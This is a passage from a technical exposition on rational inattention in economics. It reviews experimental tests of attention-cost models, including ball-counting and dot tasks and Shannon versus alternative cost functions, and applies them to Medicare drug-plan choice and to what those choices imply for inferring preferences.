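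The no-improving-attention-cycles condition, from Caplin and Dean, concerns how closely people look. Suppose a person uses signal s in problem A and signal t in problem B. Let G(A,s) be their average payoff in problem A with signal s, before subtracting the cost K(s). If the person chose both signals optimally, then

G(A,s) − K(s) ≥ G(A,t) − K(t)

G(B,t) − K(t) ≥ G(B,s) − K(s)

Adding the two lines eliminates the costs:

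G(A,s) + G(B,t) ≥ G(A,t) + G(B,s)

Swapping the signals between the problems must not raise the total payoff. The analyst can check this without knowing anything about K. With more than two problems, the same must hold for every cycle of swaps.

Caplin and Dean give an example of choices that fail the test. Two states are equally likely. In problem A, a correct answer pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the person is right two-thirds of the time in each. In problem B, a correct answer pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time in each. They earn 10 on average in A and 7.5 in B, for a total of 17.5. If they were instead right three-quarters of the time in A and two-thirds of the time in B, they would earn 11.25 and 6.67, for a total of 17.92. No cost of attention can explain why this person is more careful where less is at stake.

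The condition is simplest when the problems differ only in the reward r for a correct answer. Someone with accuracy p earns r·p on average, so the inequality becomes

(r_B − r_A)·(p_B − p_A) ≥ 0

Accuracy must not fall as the reward rises.

Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that if a person's choices satisfy both conditions, some cost of attention makes all of them optimal. Their proof treats the problem like assigning workers to jobs, with signals as the workers and decision problems as the jobs. The prices that support the best assignment serve as the costs of the signals.

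### Raising the reward

Dean and Neligh's incentive experiment used the simple version of the task. The 52 students had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, which were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and each student answered 50 times at each reward. Average accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 71, 72 and 75 percent at the higher ones. The difference between the lowest and highest rewards is significant at the 0.1 percent level.

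Signal detection theory cannot explain this rise in accuracy. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* that someone with a fixed signal should choose action *a* whenever they think state 1 is more likely than not, whatever the reward, so their accuracy should not change with it.

The pooled choices satisfy both consistency conditions. Among individual students, 81 percent showed no significant violation of either, 17 percent violated only the attention condition, and 2 percent violated only the action condition. Students were somewhat more accurate in their first block of questions. When Dean and Neligh dropped that block, the share without a significant violation rose to 88 percent.

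The 81 percent is weaker support for rational inattention than it appears. The test for individuals counts only violations too large to attribute to chance, so a student who guesses at random will usually pass. So will a student whose accuracy is the same at every reward, which is what signal detection theory predicts. A Boltzmann chooser with constant β also satisfies both conditions, since their accuracy rises with the stakes. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the setting is undemanding. When they compared several models for each student, a model in which the person gathers no information was the best fit for 29 percent of those in this experiment.

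A theory that allows any attention cost is hard to refute with an experiment that offers two options and varies the reward. Dean and Neligh therefore also varied the prior and the number of states, which tests particular cost functions more strictly. In the published version (2023), they conclude that people adjust their attention to incentives as rational inattention predicts, but not in the way the Shannon model requires.

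### Testing fixed capacity

Rising accuracy is also evidence against fixed capacity. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, developed a general test and applied it to the same 52 students. (They refer to the experiment as 1.2, its number in the 2023 article. It is Experiment 2 in the 2018 version.)

If capacity is fixed, a person can use any way of learning from one problem just as easily in the others. Replacing the attention they use in one problem with the attention they use in another should therefore never raise their payoff. Caplin and colleagues call this condition "no improving switches." It is stricter than the condition on attention cycles, which concerns only the total payoff across problems.

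The students earned 3.34 points on average when a correct answer was worth 5 points. They would have earned 3.55 if they had paid as much attention as they did when it was worth 40. A person who finds attention effortful may reasonably give up the extra 0.21 points, but a person with fixed capacity has no reason to, because paying less attention saves them nothing. If the students had paid only as much attention at the 40-point reward as they did at the 5-point reward, their average there would have fallen from 28.4 to 26.8. Swapping their attention between the two rewards would therefore have lowered their combined total, so the cycles condition holds.

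In this task, the "no improving switches" condition requires accuracy to be exactly the same at every reward. Caplin and colleagues rejected the condition (p < 0.01). In all six comparisons between a lower and a higher reward, the students would have earned more at the lower reward if they had paid the same attention as at the higher one. The largest gain was 0.43 points out of a possible 5.

They also reanalyzed data from other tasks, which helps answer the objection that the evidence comes from a few students looking at balls. In one experiment, online workers looked at 24 polygons and judged whether more had seven sides or nine. Pooled across difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 63 percent when a correct answer earned a 1 percent chance of $10 to 69 percent when it earned a 16 percent chance. The fixed-capacity model failed at all four difficulty levels. Accuracy fell to 68 percent at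 the highest reward, which violates the cycles condition, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

The results were less clear when 55 people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. They were right about 83 percent of the time at the lowest reward and improved by less than two percentage points at the highest. The difference wasn't significant, perhaps because there was little room to improve.

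The most informative comparison uses data from *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention* (Dewan and Neligh, 2019), in which the same 81 people did two tasks. In one, they counted between 38 and 42 dots. If they had been as attentive when rewards were in the bottom quarter as they were when rewards were in the top quarter, their payoff in the bottom quarter would have been higher by 24 percent of the maximum. In the other task, they judged whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, and higher rewards had no clear effect. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the results differ because extra effort doesn't improve people's judgment of angles.

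Attention therefore seems to respond to rewards mainly where effort helps. The diner deciphering a foreign menu is like someone counting dots, because ten minutes with a dictionary would be enough to translate it. Comparing two similar colors by eye may be more like the angle task, so a higher reward might not reduce mistakes. A Boltzmann model with constant β also fails on the angle task, because it predicts fewer mistakes as the reward rises.

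### Whether the adjustment is optimal

People can give a task more attention when the reward rises and still not give it the right amount. Suppose an easier version of a task would raise someone's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent. If they allocate attention optimally, each extra dollar of reward should raise the amount they would pay for the easier version by about 20 cents. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, measured what people would pay to make attention easier. In all their experiments this amount rose with the reward, but by less than it should for people who correctly judge how difficult attention is for them. The researchers suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about this difficulty. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct the problem.

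*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) found another apparent departure. Its subjects put a lot of attention into learning the state for themselves even when they could learn from other people.

People can make such errors and still satisfy the two consistency conditions. Someone who always believes attention takes twice as much effort as it does will choose exactly like someone for whom it really takes twice as much. Both satisfy the conditions, but only the first would be better off looking more closely.

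Checking the conditions also requires information that a value learner lacks. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that these tests take place where the researcher knows people's prior beliefs and what each option pays. In the balls task, the experimenters set the payoffs themselves. If an analyst knows neither the person's values nor their costs of attention, any choices satisfy both conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the analyst can explain them by assuming that the person values every outcome equally and has no costs of attention. The paper excludes this trivial explanation by requiring the conditions to hold by some minimum margin.

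### Letting β vary with the task

An analyst could keep the Boltzmann model and estimate a separate β for each task. This works fairly well for the incentive experiment. With one β per reward, the model can match the average accuracy at all four rewards, although β has to fall steeply as the reward rises (the Shannon model has the same difficulty with λ). The fit isn't perfect, because the Boltzmann model predicts the same accuracy in both states for any β. At the lowest reward, the students chose option a 57 percent of the time, even though a and b were equally attractive beforehand, so they were right more often in state 1 than in state 2.

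The added-option experiment is a much bigger problem for the Boltzmann model. With 51 red balls and only a and b available, b was worth 2 to 5 points more than a. For any β ≥ 0, the model predicts that people will choose b at least half the time, but the students chose it 28.3 percent of the time. Giving each student their own β doesn't help, because the average prediction would still be at least 50 percent.

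Before anyone looked at the screen, the expected value of b was between 41 and 47.5 points in the four versions. If the analyst used that value instead, the model would explain why students tended to avoid b. But it would also predict that students would choose b equally often whatever was on the screen, whereas they chose it 28.3 percent of the time with 51 red balls and 4.8 percent with 49.

An analyst can match both frequencies by estimating two free numbers, β and a default tendency towards a. If both numbers stay fixed when c is added to the menu, the model predicts that people will choose b less often, but they chose it almost twice as often. The analyst would have to estimate new numbers for the new menu. Under rational inattention, people chose b more often because adding c made it worthwhile to look.

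The choice of model affects the values inferred here. From the students' choices with 51 red balls, an analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that b is worth less than a when those are the only options, but more than a when c is also available. Adding c did not change the points awarded for a or b.

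## What attention costs look like

The balls experiments show that people look more closely when the reward is larger. To infer values from choices, an analyst also needs to know how much more closely, and that depends on the cost of information. Most applied work assumes the Shannon cost, largely because it is easy to work with. Its only free parameter is λ, so once a person's choices in one problem determine λ, the model predicts their choices in every other problem. Dean and Neligh tested three of these predictions.

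All three come from a single equation. Suppose a person sometimes chooses a and sometimes b. Let γ(ω|a) be the probability that the state is ω given that they chose a, which is their posterior when they choose it. By Bayes' rule, it equals p(ω)·π(a|ω)/π(a). Substituting the Matějka–McKay formula and dividing by the same expression for b leaves

ln[γ(ω|a)/γ(ω|b)] = [v(a,ω) − v(b,ω)]/λ

In a task with two equally likely states and a reward r for the correct answer, the person is equally accurate in both states. If p is that accuracy, the equation becomes

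ln[p/(1−p)] = r/λ

The log odds of a correct choice therefore rise in proportion to the reward. The prior does not appear in the equation, so a small shift in the prior should leave the posteriors unchanged. The state affects choices only through the payoffs, so if each option has the same payoff in two states, people should make errors equally often in both.

### How fast accuracy rises with the reward

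In the incentive experiment, accuracy rose from 67 percent at 5 points to 75 percent at 95 points. Dividing the incentive by the log odds of a correct answer gives λ at each level. At 5 points, the odds were 67 to 33 and the log odds were 0.71, so λ is about 7 points. At 95 points, the odds were 3 to 1 and the log odds were 1.10, so λ is about 86 points.

| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | λ implied by this accuracy alone | Accuracy predicted by the best single λ (72 points) |
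|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 52% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 64% |
| 70 | 72% | 74 | 73% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | 79% |

With λ = 7, the students would have made fewer than one error in half a million answers at the highest reward, but they made one in four. Accuracy rises with the reward, as rational inattention predicts, though much more slowly than in the Shannon model.

The Boltzmann model with a constant β fails in the same way, because it makes the same predictions as the Shannon model when the answers are equally attractive beforehand. To fit the data, β would have to fall from 0.14 to 0.012. This experiment is therefore no reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to the Shannon model.

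Pooling different students exaggerates the failure. Suppose half of them have λ = 2, the other half have λ = 200, and all of them follow the Shannon model perfectly. Their average accuracy would be 72 percent at 5 points and 81 percent at 95 points. An analyst who treated them as one person would infer that λ rose from about 5 to 66, although nobody's λ changed. The students with λ = 2 are right so often at 5 points that they have little room to improve, and the others improve slowly as the reward rises.

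Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for the Shannon model in 66 and significantly too fast in 8. Twenty-one students had only "too slow" violations, 4 had only "too fast" ones, 2 had both, and 21 had neither. Excluding students who violated the general consistency conditions left 42 "too slow" and 5 "too fast" violations in 178 comparisons. The Shannon model therefore does fail, but by less and for fewer students than it appears to in the pooled data. Some screens may also have been easier than others, which would make a single student's accuracy rise too slowly for the same reason that pooling students does. Dean and Neligh expect this effect to be small because screens with 100 randomly placed balls are all about equally difficult.

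In *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) measure the cost of attention without assuming a formula for it. They compare an attentive person to a firm that produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price, with accuracy as the product and the reward as the price. If a student is 4 percentage points more accurate when the reward is 40 points than when it is 5, the extra accuracy must have cost at least 0.04 × 5 points, or the student would have chosen it at the lower reward too. It must also have cost at most 0.04 × 40 points, or it wouldn't have been worthwhile at the higher reward. Adding up these limits over the four rewards puts the cost of going from 67 to 75 percent accuracy between 2.7 and 5.2 points per question. The limits also hold for the average of students with different costs, as long as each student chooses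 optimally.

### When one answer becomes more likely

In the earlier example of a safe and a risky option, the person's two posteriors stayed the same for every prior between 0.27 and 0.73, and outside that range the person stopped looking. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 students, who earned $10 for correctly saying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. In each block of questions, the students knew the chance of 47 red balls, which was 50, 60, 75 or 85 percent.

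Suppose a student is right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer they give, when both answers are equally likely. If the chance that the correct answer is 47 rises to 60 percent, the Shannon model predicts that the student will answer "47" three-quarters of the time instead of half, and that each answer will still be right 70 percent of the time. At 75 percent, answering "47" without looking is right more often than the student's usual judgment, so the student should stop looking and always give that answer.

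The evidence for this is mixed. At each of the three uneven priors, some students should have stopped looking at the screen, judging by their accuracy at even odds. Of these students, 35, 27 and 29 percent gave the same answer every time, compared with 0, 7 and 13 percent of those who should have kept looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the students who should have stopped still sometimes gave the less likely answer. Dean and Neligh regard these success rates as lower bounds, because someone who normally wouldn't look might do so when a screen is unusually easy.

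Among students who clearly should have kept looking, the posteriors moved little from where they were at even odds. Only one of six comparisons was significant at the 10 percent level. However, these comparisons used 28, 10 and 8 students at the three priors, so they could easily have missed moderate shifts.

The same experiment is clearer evidence against the Boltzmann model. When there were 53 red balls, the share of students who wrongly answered "47" rose from 29 percent when the two counts were equally likely to 38, 40 and 51 percent as the prior probability of 47 increased. A correct answer was worth $10 throughout, so a Boltzmann model with constant β predicts 29 percent every time. Rational inattention predicts the rise because of the default tendency in the Matějka–McKay formula.

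### When different states pay the same

In another experiment, 23 students had to say whether there were at most 50 red balls or more than 50, again for $10. The number of equally likely states ranged from 8 (47 to 54 red balls) to 20 (41 to 60). A correct answer paid the same whether there were 51 red balls or 60, so the Shannon model predicts the same error rate in both cases. The Boltzmann model does too, because the value gap is $10 in every state.

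As intuition suggests, Dean and Neligh found that people made fewer errors when the number of balls was further from 50, with each additional ball of distance raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points (p < 0.001). Economists use the term "perceptual distance" for the property that similar states are harder to tell apart. The Shannon model lacks this property, and *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites several papers that criticize it for that. Dewan and Neligh also found violations of the model's prediction that distance doesn't affect accuracy when people counted dots.

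This failure depends on the task. Dean and Neligh found no systematic violations in an earlier version of the experiment, where the stimuli had no natural perceptual distance. The Shannon model may therefore work better when the possibilities differ in kind, such as the different medical conditions a patient might have, than when they lie along a scale.

A difficult judgment can look like a small difference in value, as with the hidden error in a chatbot's answer. Students with the same amount at stake might choose correctly 60 percent of the time with 51 red balls and 90 percent of the time with 60 red balls, because the second number is easier to judge. Both models would wrongly imply that a correct answer is worth over five times as much with 60 red balls.

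### Other costs of information

Researchers have proposed several ways to repair the Shannon model. Most keep its basic structure, in which the cost of a signal is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, but measure uncertainty differently. A cost with this structure is called posterior-separable. If U measures the uncertainty of a belief, and signal s occurs with probability π(s) and produces the posterior γ(s), the cost is

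K = λ·[U(prior) − Σ π(s)·U(γ(s))]

U must be concave so that information never has a negative cost. When U is Shannon's entropy, the cost is the Shannon cost. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) lists other common members of the family, including one based on the variance that remains after the person observes the signal.

The choice of U changes how much weak evidence costs relative to strong evidence. For the coin under the cup, a belief with probability p of heads has variance p(1−p), which is 0.25 before looking and 0.1875 after a glimpse that is right three times in four. The glimpse removes 25 percent of the variance but only 19 percent of the entropy. With a cost based on variance, accuracy rises linearly with the reward until the person is always right. Under the Shannon cost, accuracy approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, because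 the marginal cost of further accuracy grows without limit.

Generalized entropy adds one parameter, ρ, to the Shannon cost. It replaces the terms p·ln p in Shannon's entropy with terms proportional to p raised to the power 2 − ρ, and it approaches Shannon's entropy as ρ approaches 1. A higher ρ raises the cost of going from fairly sure to very sure. In the two-state task, the marginal cost of accuracy is 1.55 times as high at 75 percent accuracy as at 67 percent under the Shannon model, and about 31 times as high with ρ = 13.4, the value that best fits the incentive experiment.

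Another option is to keep mutual information but raise it to a power σ, so that the cost is λ·I^σ, where I is the mutual information. In the two-state task, the person then chooses the accuracy p at which

r = λσ·I^(σ−1)·ln[p/(1−p)]

When σ = 1, this reduces to the Shannon prediction. When σ is greater than 1, the extra factor grows as the person acquires more information, so accuracy rises more slowly. Dean and Neligh estimate σ at 4.23 in the incentive experiment, so doubling the amount of information multiplies its cost by about 19. Unlike generalized entropy, this cost doesn't require posteriors to stay the same when the prior shifts, because it is not posterior-separable.

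Neither change makes 51 red balls harder to judge than 60. To capture that difference, the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed neighborhood-based costs, which divide the states into overlapping groups and assign a cost to learning which state within each group is true. In Dean and Neligh's version, one group contains every state, and each pair of adjacent numbers forms another. Telling 50 from 51 therefore has both a general and a local cost, whereas telling 45 from 55 directly has only the general cost.

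When the state varies continuously, such costs can lead to a charge based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of each signal changes as the state changes slightly. Zhang (2026), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, studies a person choosing between two options under this charge. Let p(t) be the probability of choosing the right-hand option in state t, and p′(t) its slope. The cost is then proportional to the average over states of

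p′(t)² / [p(t)·(1−p(t))]

Under the Shannon cost, a person can switch abruptly from one option to the other at the threshold, but under this cost such a jump would have infinite cost. Zhang proves that if all states are equally likely beforehand and the advantage of the right-hand option rises with t, the best response is an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle, unless the person doesn't look at all. Psychologists have long found curves of this shape when people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two tones is higher. Higher stakes make the curve steeper near the threshold.

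*Modeling information acquisition* covers further alternatives, including a nested version of Shannon's entropy in which a person first learns which group of similar states they are in and then learns about the states within that group. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proposes a cost that is not posterior-separable. This cost lets people become certain about some events but still treats states with equal payoffs alike, so it would not explain why errors cluster near the threshold.

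### Which costs fit best

Dean and Neligh fitted four of these models to the pooled choices in the incentive and many-states experiments. The table gives each model's Bayesian information criterion (lower is better), which penalizes extra parameters.

| Cost function | Incentive experiment | Many-states experiment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighborhoods with Shannon's entropy | 379 | 326 | 1,690 |
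| Neighborhoods with mutual information raised to a power | 55 | 334 | 670 |
| Neighborhoods with generalized entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

With only two possible numbers of red balls, 49 and 51, neighborhoods make no difference, so the first two models give identical results in the incentive experiment. Generalized entropy and the power of mutual information both fit much better there because they allow accuracy to rise slowly. With σ = 4.23, the power of mutual information predicts accuracies of 67, 72, 73 and 74 percent, close to the observed 67, 71, 72 and 75. In the many-states experiment, neighborhoods account for nearly all the improvement. Fitting the two experiments together requires both changes, and the version with generalized entropy fits best. According to the published version's abstract, too, the cost that best fits people's choices allows a more flexible response to incentives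 and makes some states harder to distinguish than others.

Dean and Neligh estimated ρ separately for each experiment and found 13.41 in the incentive experiment and 1.05, almost exactly Shannon's value, in the many-states experiment. The reward in the many-states experiment was always $10, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to different rewards. These results don't give a universal formula for attention, and a researcher couldn't safely use the cost estimated from one task to predict behavior in the other.

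The best-fitting model also varies from student to student. In the incentive experiment, one of the two more flexible costs fit best for 42 percent of students, and Shannon's entropy for 29 percent. The rest were the students who seemed to gather no information. In the many-states experiment, a model with neighborhoods fit best for 73 percent. In the experiment with changing priors, mutual information raised to a power fit best for 43 percent, more than any other cost. It is the only one of these costs that lets posteriors change with the prior, so this result weakens the partial support for the prediction that posteriors stay the same.

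Some experiments have supported the Shannon model. Dean and Neligh mention one by Sandro Ambuehl and colleagues, which confirmed two of the model's predictions about people deciding whether to take part in a transaction. One was that people who find information more costly respond more strongly to changes in the payment for participating. But many other cost functions predict this too, so the results don't favor Shannon's in particular.

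### Costs estimated person by person

Dewan and Neligh estimated a separate attention cost for each of their 81 participants, with no pooling. In their dots task, each person answered 100 questions, one at every reward from 1 to 100 points, so they could trace how that person's accuracy changed with the reward.

Each cost function predicts a curve with a different shape. With five equally likely answers (38 to 42 dots), the Shannon model predicts

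p = exp(r/λ) / [4 + exp(r/λ)]

This is an S-shaped curve that starts at 20 percent, the accuracy of a blind guess. If people instead receive normally distributed readings of the number of dots, with an attention cost proportional to the precision of the readings, each additional point of reward improves accuracy by less than the one before. Tsallis entropy, another generalization of Shannon's entropy, can produce either shape or a straight line.

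A fixed cost of attention makes accuracy jump at a threshold as the reward rises. Suppose a person is right 30 percent of the time at a glance and 80 percent of the time after an effort that costs them 30 points. The effort raises their chance of winning the reward by 50 percentage points, so they make it only when the reward exceeds 60 points. They are equally accurate at 61 points and at 100, so an observer can tell from their accuracy only whether the reward is above or below 60.

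The choices of 70 of the 81 people were consistent with some cost of attention, and 42 of these 70 became more accurate as the reward rose. Among the 42, the Shannon cost fit best for 19, a fixed cost for 10, Tsallis entropy for 7, and normally distributed readings for 6. The Shannon model was the best fit for more people than any other model, but for fewer than half of the 42.

Some of the individual classifications are uncertain, because 100 right or wrong answers are too few to show the shape of a curve clearly. Dewan and Neligh could not rule out a jump in accuracy for 29 of the 42 people, although a fixed cost was the best fit for only 10. Selecting only people who responded to rewards also leaves out those who were equally accurate at every reward, either because they never made an effort or because they always did.

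### What a wrong cost does to an inferred value

Suppose an analyst knows how accurate the students were in the incentive experiment but not how much they could win. The students answered 67 percent of one set of questions correctly and 75 percent of another. Under either the Shannon or the Boltzmann model, the inferred value gap between the right and wrong answers is the log odds multiplied by λ (or divided by β), which gives 0.71λ and 1.10λ. The second gap is 1.55 times the first for any value of λ. The actual rewards were 5 and 95 points, a ratio of 19. If the analyst had learned λ from the 5-point questions, they would infer a reward of about 8 points for the second set instead of 95.

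An analyst who applies one λ to the pooled choices gets the same wrong answer whether accuracy rose slowly because of the shape of each student's attention cost or because the students differed from one another.

If the analyst instead used mutual information raised to the power 4.23, they would infer gaps of about 6 and 126 points, a ratio of about 20. This is much closer, as expected, because Dean and Neligh estimated the power from the same choices. But if the students had been right 74 percent of the time instead of 75, the second estimate would have been 91 points instead of 126. When accuracy barely responds to the stakes, even an analyst with the right cost function needs a lot of data to tell a large difference in value from a very large one.

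## Evidence from markets and the preferences it implies

In a market, unlike in the balls task, researchers don't know what each option is truly worth to the person choosing. They can still look for mistakes by finding two things that should matter equally to a shopper, one easy to see and the other hard to work out. In insurance, for example, a dollar of premium should matter as much as a dollar of later bills, but only the premium is in the listed price.

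### Medicare drug plans

Brown and Jeon (2023), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, studied how people choose prescription drug insurance in Medicare, the US health program for older people. Each plan's premium appears on the Medicare website. The out-of-pocket cost, which a person pays for drugs on top of the premium, depends on which drugs they will need and on the plan's deductible, copayments and gaps in coverage. (The figures come from the August 2023 draft. The abstract of the published version, Brown and Jeon (2024), reports the same main findings.)

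Many people keep last year's plan, so Brown and Jeon looked only at those who had to choose, either because they were new to the program or because their old plan was no longer available. This left 206,851 choices by 90,187 people, with about 26 plans available each time. To estimate what each plan would have cost a person, Brown and Jeon applied the plan's rules to drug claims and averaged the results over people with similar past drug use. People chose plans that cost about $600 a year more, in premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs combined, than the cheapest one available to them.

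This overspending isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person may prefer a particular insurer or a less risky plan. It is more informative to see how choices change when there is more to gain from research.

### How choices change with the stakes

Brown and Jeon measured the stakes by the standard deviation of out-of-pocket costs across a person's available plans, which averaged $227. Their version of rational inattention predicts that as the stakes rise, the share of people who choose the cheapest plan first falls and then rises. When out-of-pocket costs hardly differ, picking a low premium usually gives the cheapest plan. As the costs spread out, the premium becomes a poor guide, and more people miss the cheapest plan even though they do more research. When the differences are very large, people do enough research to find it more often. A Boltzmann model with a constant β on total cost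 instead predicts that the share keeps rising as the differences grow.

The data show the U-shape. When Brown and Jeon compared different people, the probability of choosing the cheapest plan was lowest at stakes of about $555. But people with high stakes tend to be less healthy, and they may also have different tastes or find research harder, so Brown and Jeon also compared the same person's choices in different years.

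| Stakes, in fifths of the sample | Change in the chance of choosing the cheapest plan, comparing different people | The same change, comparing each person with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | baseline | baseline |
| Second | −5.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Third | −5.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Fourth | −6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Highest | −4.9 points | −0.9 points |

More than half of the dip disappears in the same-person comparison, so most of it reflects differences between people. The remainder is less certain, because a smooth curve fitted to the same-person data turns upwards at about $355 but its initial downward slope is not statistically significant. When Brown and Jeon used people's actual drug purchases instead of expected ones, the same-person dip never exceeded 0.9 points. These changes are small, although the share of people choosing the cheapest plan did not rise much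 above 10 percent at any level of stakes.

### Premium dollars and out-of-pocket dollars

Brown and Jeon also fitted a Boltzmann model with a separate weight for each kind of cost. An extra $100 of premium lowered the log odds of choosing a plan by 0.233, while an extra $100 of out-of-pocket cost lowered them by only 0.017. Taken literally, these weights imply that people would pay almost $1,400 more out of pocket for drugs to save $100 in premiums. A program that learned these values would recommend plans with low premiums and high out-of-pocket costs.

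Rational inattention can explain the gap without assuming such a preference. In the Matějka–McKay formula, a cost that people see before doing any research lowers the plan's value and also creates a default tendency against the plan. A hidden cost only lowers the plan's value, because people don't know about it before they do research.

Suppose the plans look alike beforehand except for their premiums. Let σ be the standard deviation of the person's prior about each plan's out-of-pocket cost, with σ and λ both in dollars. For a mathematically convenient family of priors, called Cardell distributions, Brown and Jeon's result is

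weight on out-of-pocket cost / weight on premium = 1 − 1/ℓ, where ℓ = √(1 + 0.61·σ²/λ²)

An out-of-pocket dollar gets 21 percent of the weight of a premium dollar if σ equals λ, and 75 percent if σ is five times λ. The person cares equally about both dollars in each case, but has more reason to investigate the hidden out-of-pocket cost when σ is large.

The weights should therefore converge as the stakes rise, and they do. An extra $100 of premium lowered the log odds by 0.256 at stakes of $100, but by only 0.076 at stakes of $1,000. When Brown and Jeon used only changes in the same person's stakes, the premium's weight still fell, but less than half as fast. The weight on out-of-pocket cost stayed nearly constant, which also fits the simplest version of the model, where the weight is 1/λ regardless of the stakes.

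When the analysis let the weights vary with the stakes, people appeared to slightly prefer higher out-of-pocket costs, which fits neither model. This may be because the analysis also controls for deductibles and other coverage rules. Someone who takes a low deductible as a sign of low bills would appear to care about the deductible but not the bills.

### Whether the two dollars matter equally

To estimate λ, Brown and Jeon assume that fully informed people would value the two kinds of dollar equally. They therefore attribute the whole gap between the weights to hidden costs. Choices alone can't confirm this, because a person who doesn't know about a cost may choose the same plan as one who doesn't care about it.

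The estimate of λ depends heavily on the assumption that informed people care equally about out-of-pocket and premium dollars. In a version of the Boltzmann model that allows some insurers to be more popular than others, an out-of-pocket dollar has 19 percent of the weight of a premium dollar, instead of 7 percent. If informed people cared half as much about out-of-pocket dollars as about premium dollars, the formula above would explain this 19 percent with a λ less than a third as large.

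Several facts support the assumption. People pay premiums and drug bills at similar times, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain why they would care more about premiums. Drug bills are also uncertain, which should make cautious people dislike them more. Brown and Jeon cite an experiment by Jeffrey Kling and colleagues in which people chose cheaper plans when they received information that was easier to use, which would be surprising if they didn't care about the costs. A fixed difference in tastes wouldn't explain why the weights on premiums and drug bills converge as the same person's stakes rise.

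Measurement error makes this result less certain. The expected bills are the researchers' estimates, and a person who expects different bills will respond less to those estimates even after careful research. When people's actual drug purchases are used instead, the weight on out-of-pocket cost rises only to about a tenth of the weight on the premium, but actual purchases are also an imperfect guide to what people expected. It is much easier to believe that people care equally about the two costs than that they care fourteen times as much about the premium, but some of the gap attributed to inattention may have other causes.

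The model is less convincing about other values. Its weights on staying with a previous insurer and on a dollar imply that people would pay about $5,500 a year to stay, more than four times the average total cost of a plan. It seems more likely that many people stay out of habit or because they know the name, which would be a default tendency. But the main version of the model assumes that all plans have the same prior apart from what people already know about them, and it treats the pull of a familiar insurer as part of that insurer's value. So it corrects the value of out-of-pocket costs but may badly misjudge the value of the insurer.

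### What the models imply about policy

Brown and Jeon used their model to simulate what people would choose with full information. The average premium would rise from $570 to $642, and the average out-of-pocket cost would fall from $713 to $601. People would gain the equivalent of $412 a year, including $127 from no longer spending effort on research. Whether that effort should count as a loss is a separate question. Brown and Jeon cite a survey in which enrollees spent an average of three hours considering plans, so the $127 comes to about $42 an hour, which is high but not absurd.

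Only about $38 of the gain is money saved on premiums and drugs. Most of the rest comes from plans that suit people better in other ways, such as quality and risk, so that part of the estimate depends on how well the model measures those preferences. With full information, people would still spend $538 more than the cheapest plan costs, compared with $569 now. The model therefore attributes most of the overspending to preferences, but the implausible value of a familiar insurer is a reason to doubt that conclusion.

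The models' predictions differ most for policies that simplify the choice. Brown and Jeon simulated removing the quarter of plans with the lowest average value for people of a given age, and capping out-of-pocket costs at $5,000 a year.

| Model | Annual gain per person from removing the worst quarter of plans | Annual gain per person from a $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | $55 | $386 |
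| Boltzmann with equal weights on the two costs | −$19 | $351 |
| Boltzmann with separate weights | −$7 | $73 |

In a Boltzmann model that treats all the noise as taste, removing plans can only hurt, because someone may have had a personal reason to want each one. Under rational inattention, some people chose the removed plans by mistake. About four-fifths of the $55 comes from spending less effort on research, and people save that effort only if they know the bad plans are gone. If too many plans are removed, the gain becomes a loss, because people with unusual needs can no longer find a suitable one.

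The two Boltzmann models differ about the cap because they value out-of-pocket dollars differently. With separate weights, the model counts each one as worth only 19 cents, so it values about $380 of savings on drugs at only $73. (None of these figures includes any increase in premiums to pay for the cap.)

The models differ much less in how well they fit the choices. Over roughly 40,000 choices, the typical probability that the rational inattention model gave to the plan a person chose was less than 1 percent higher, in relative terms, than under the Boltzmann model with separate weights. The rational inattention model also has more parameters. Csaba (2018), in *Attentional Complements*, likewise found that the two kinds of model can fit the same data about equally well but make very different predictions about new situations.

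### Promotions and package sizes

Retail promotions offer another way to separate value from attention. A display at the end of an aisle helps shoppers notice a detergent but doesn't make it clean better. If an analyst adds displays to a Boltzmann model as a product feature, the model counts their effect as part of the detergent's value. Under rational inattention, the display changes only what shoppers believe before looking closely, so the analyst can treat its effect as part of their default tendency to choose the detergent and remove that effect before ranking the products.

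In *Rational inattention as an empirical framework for discrete choice and consumer-welfare evaluation*, Joo (2023) used promotions in this way to test rational inattention against a model of fully informed shoppers. Joo proved that for any set of values, any λ and any positive overall choice probabilities, some prior would make those probabilities optimal. This makes the model as easy to estimate as a Boltzmann model, but the analyst never learns what the prior is. In *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025) object that the beliefs the model requires differ substantially from the actual range of products on the market. Someone who had shopped in that market for years would be unlikely to hold those beliefs.

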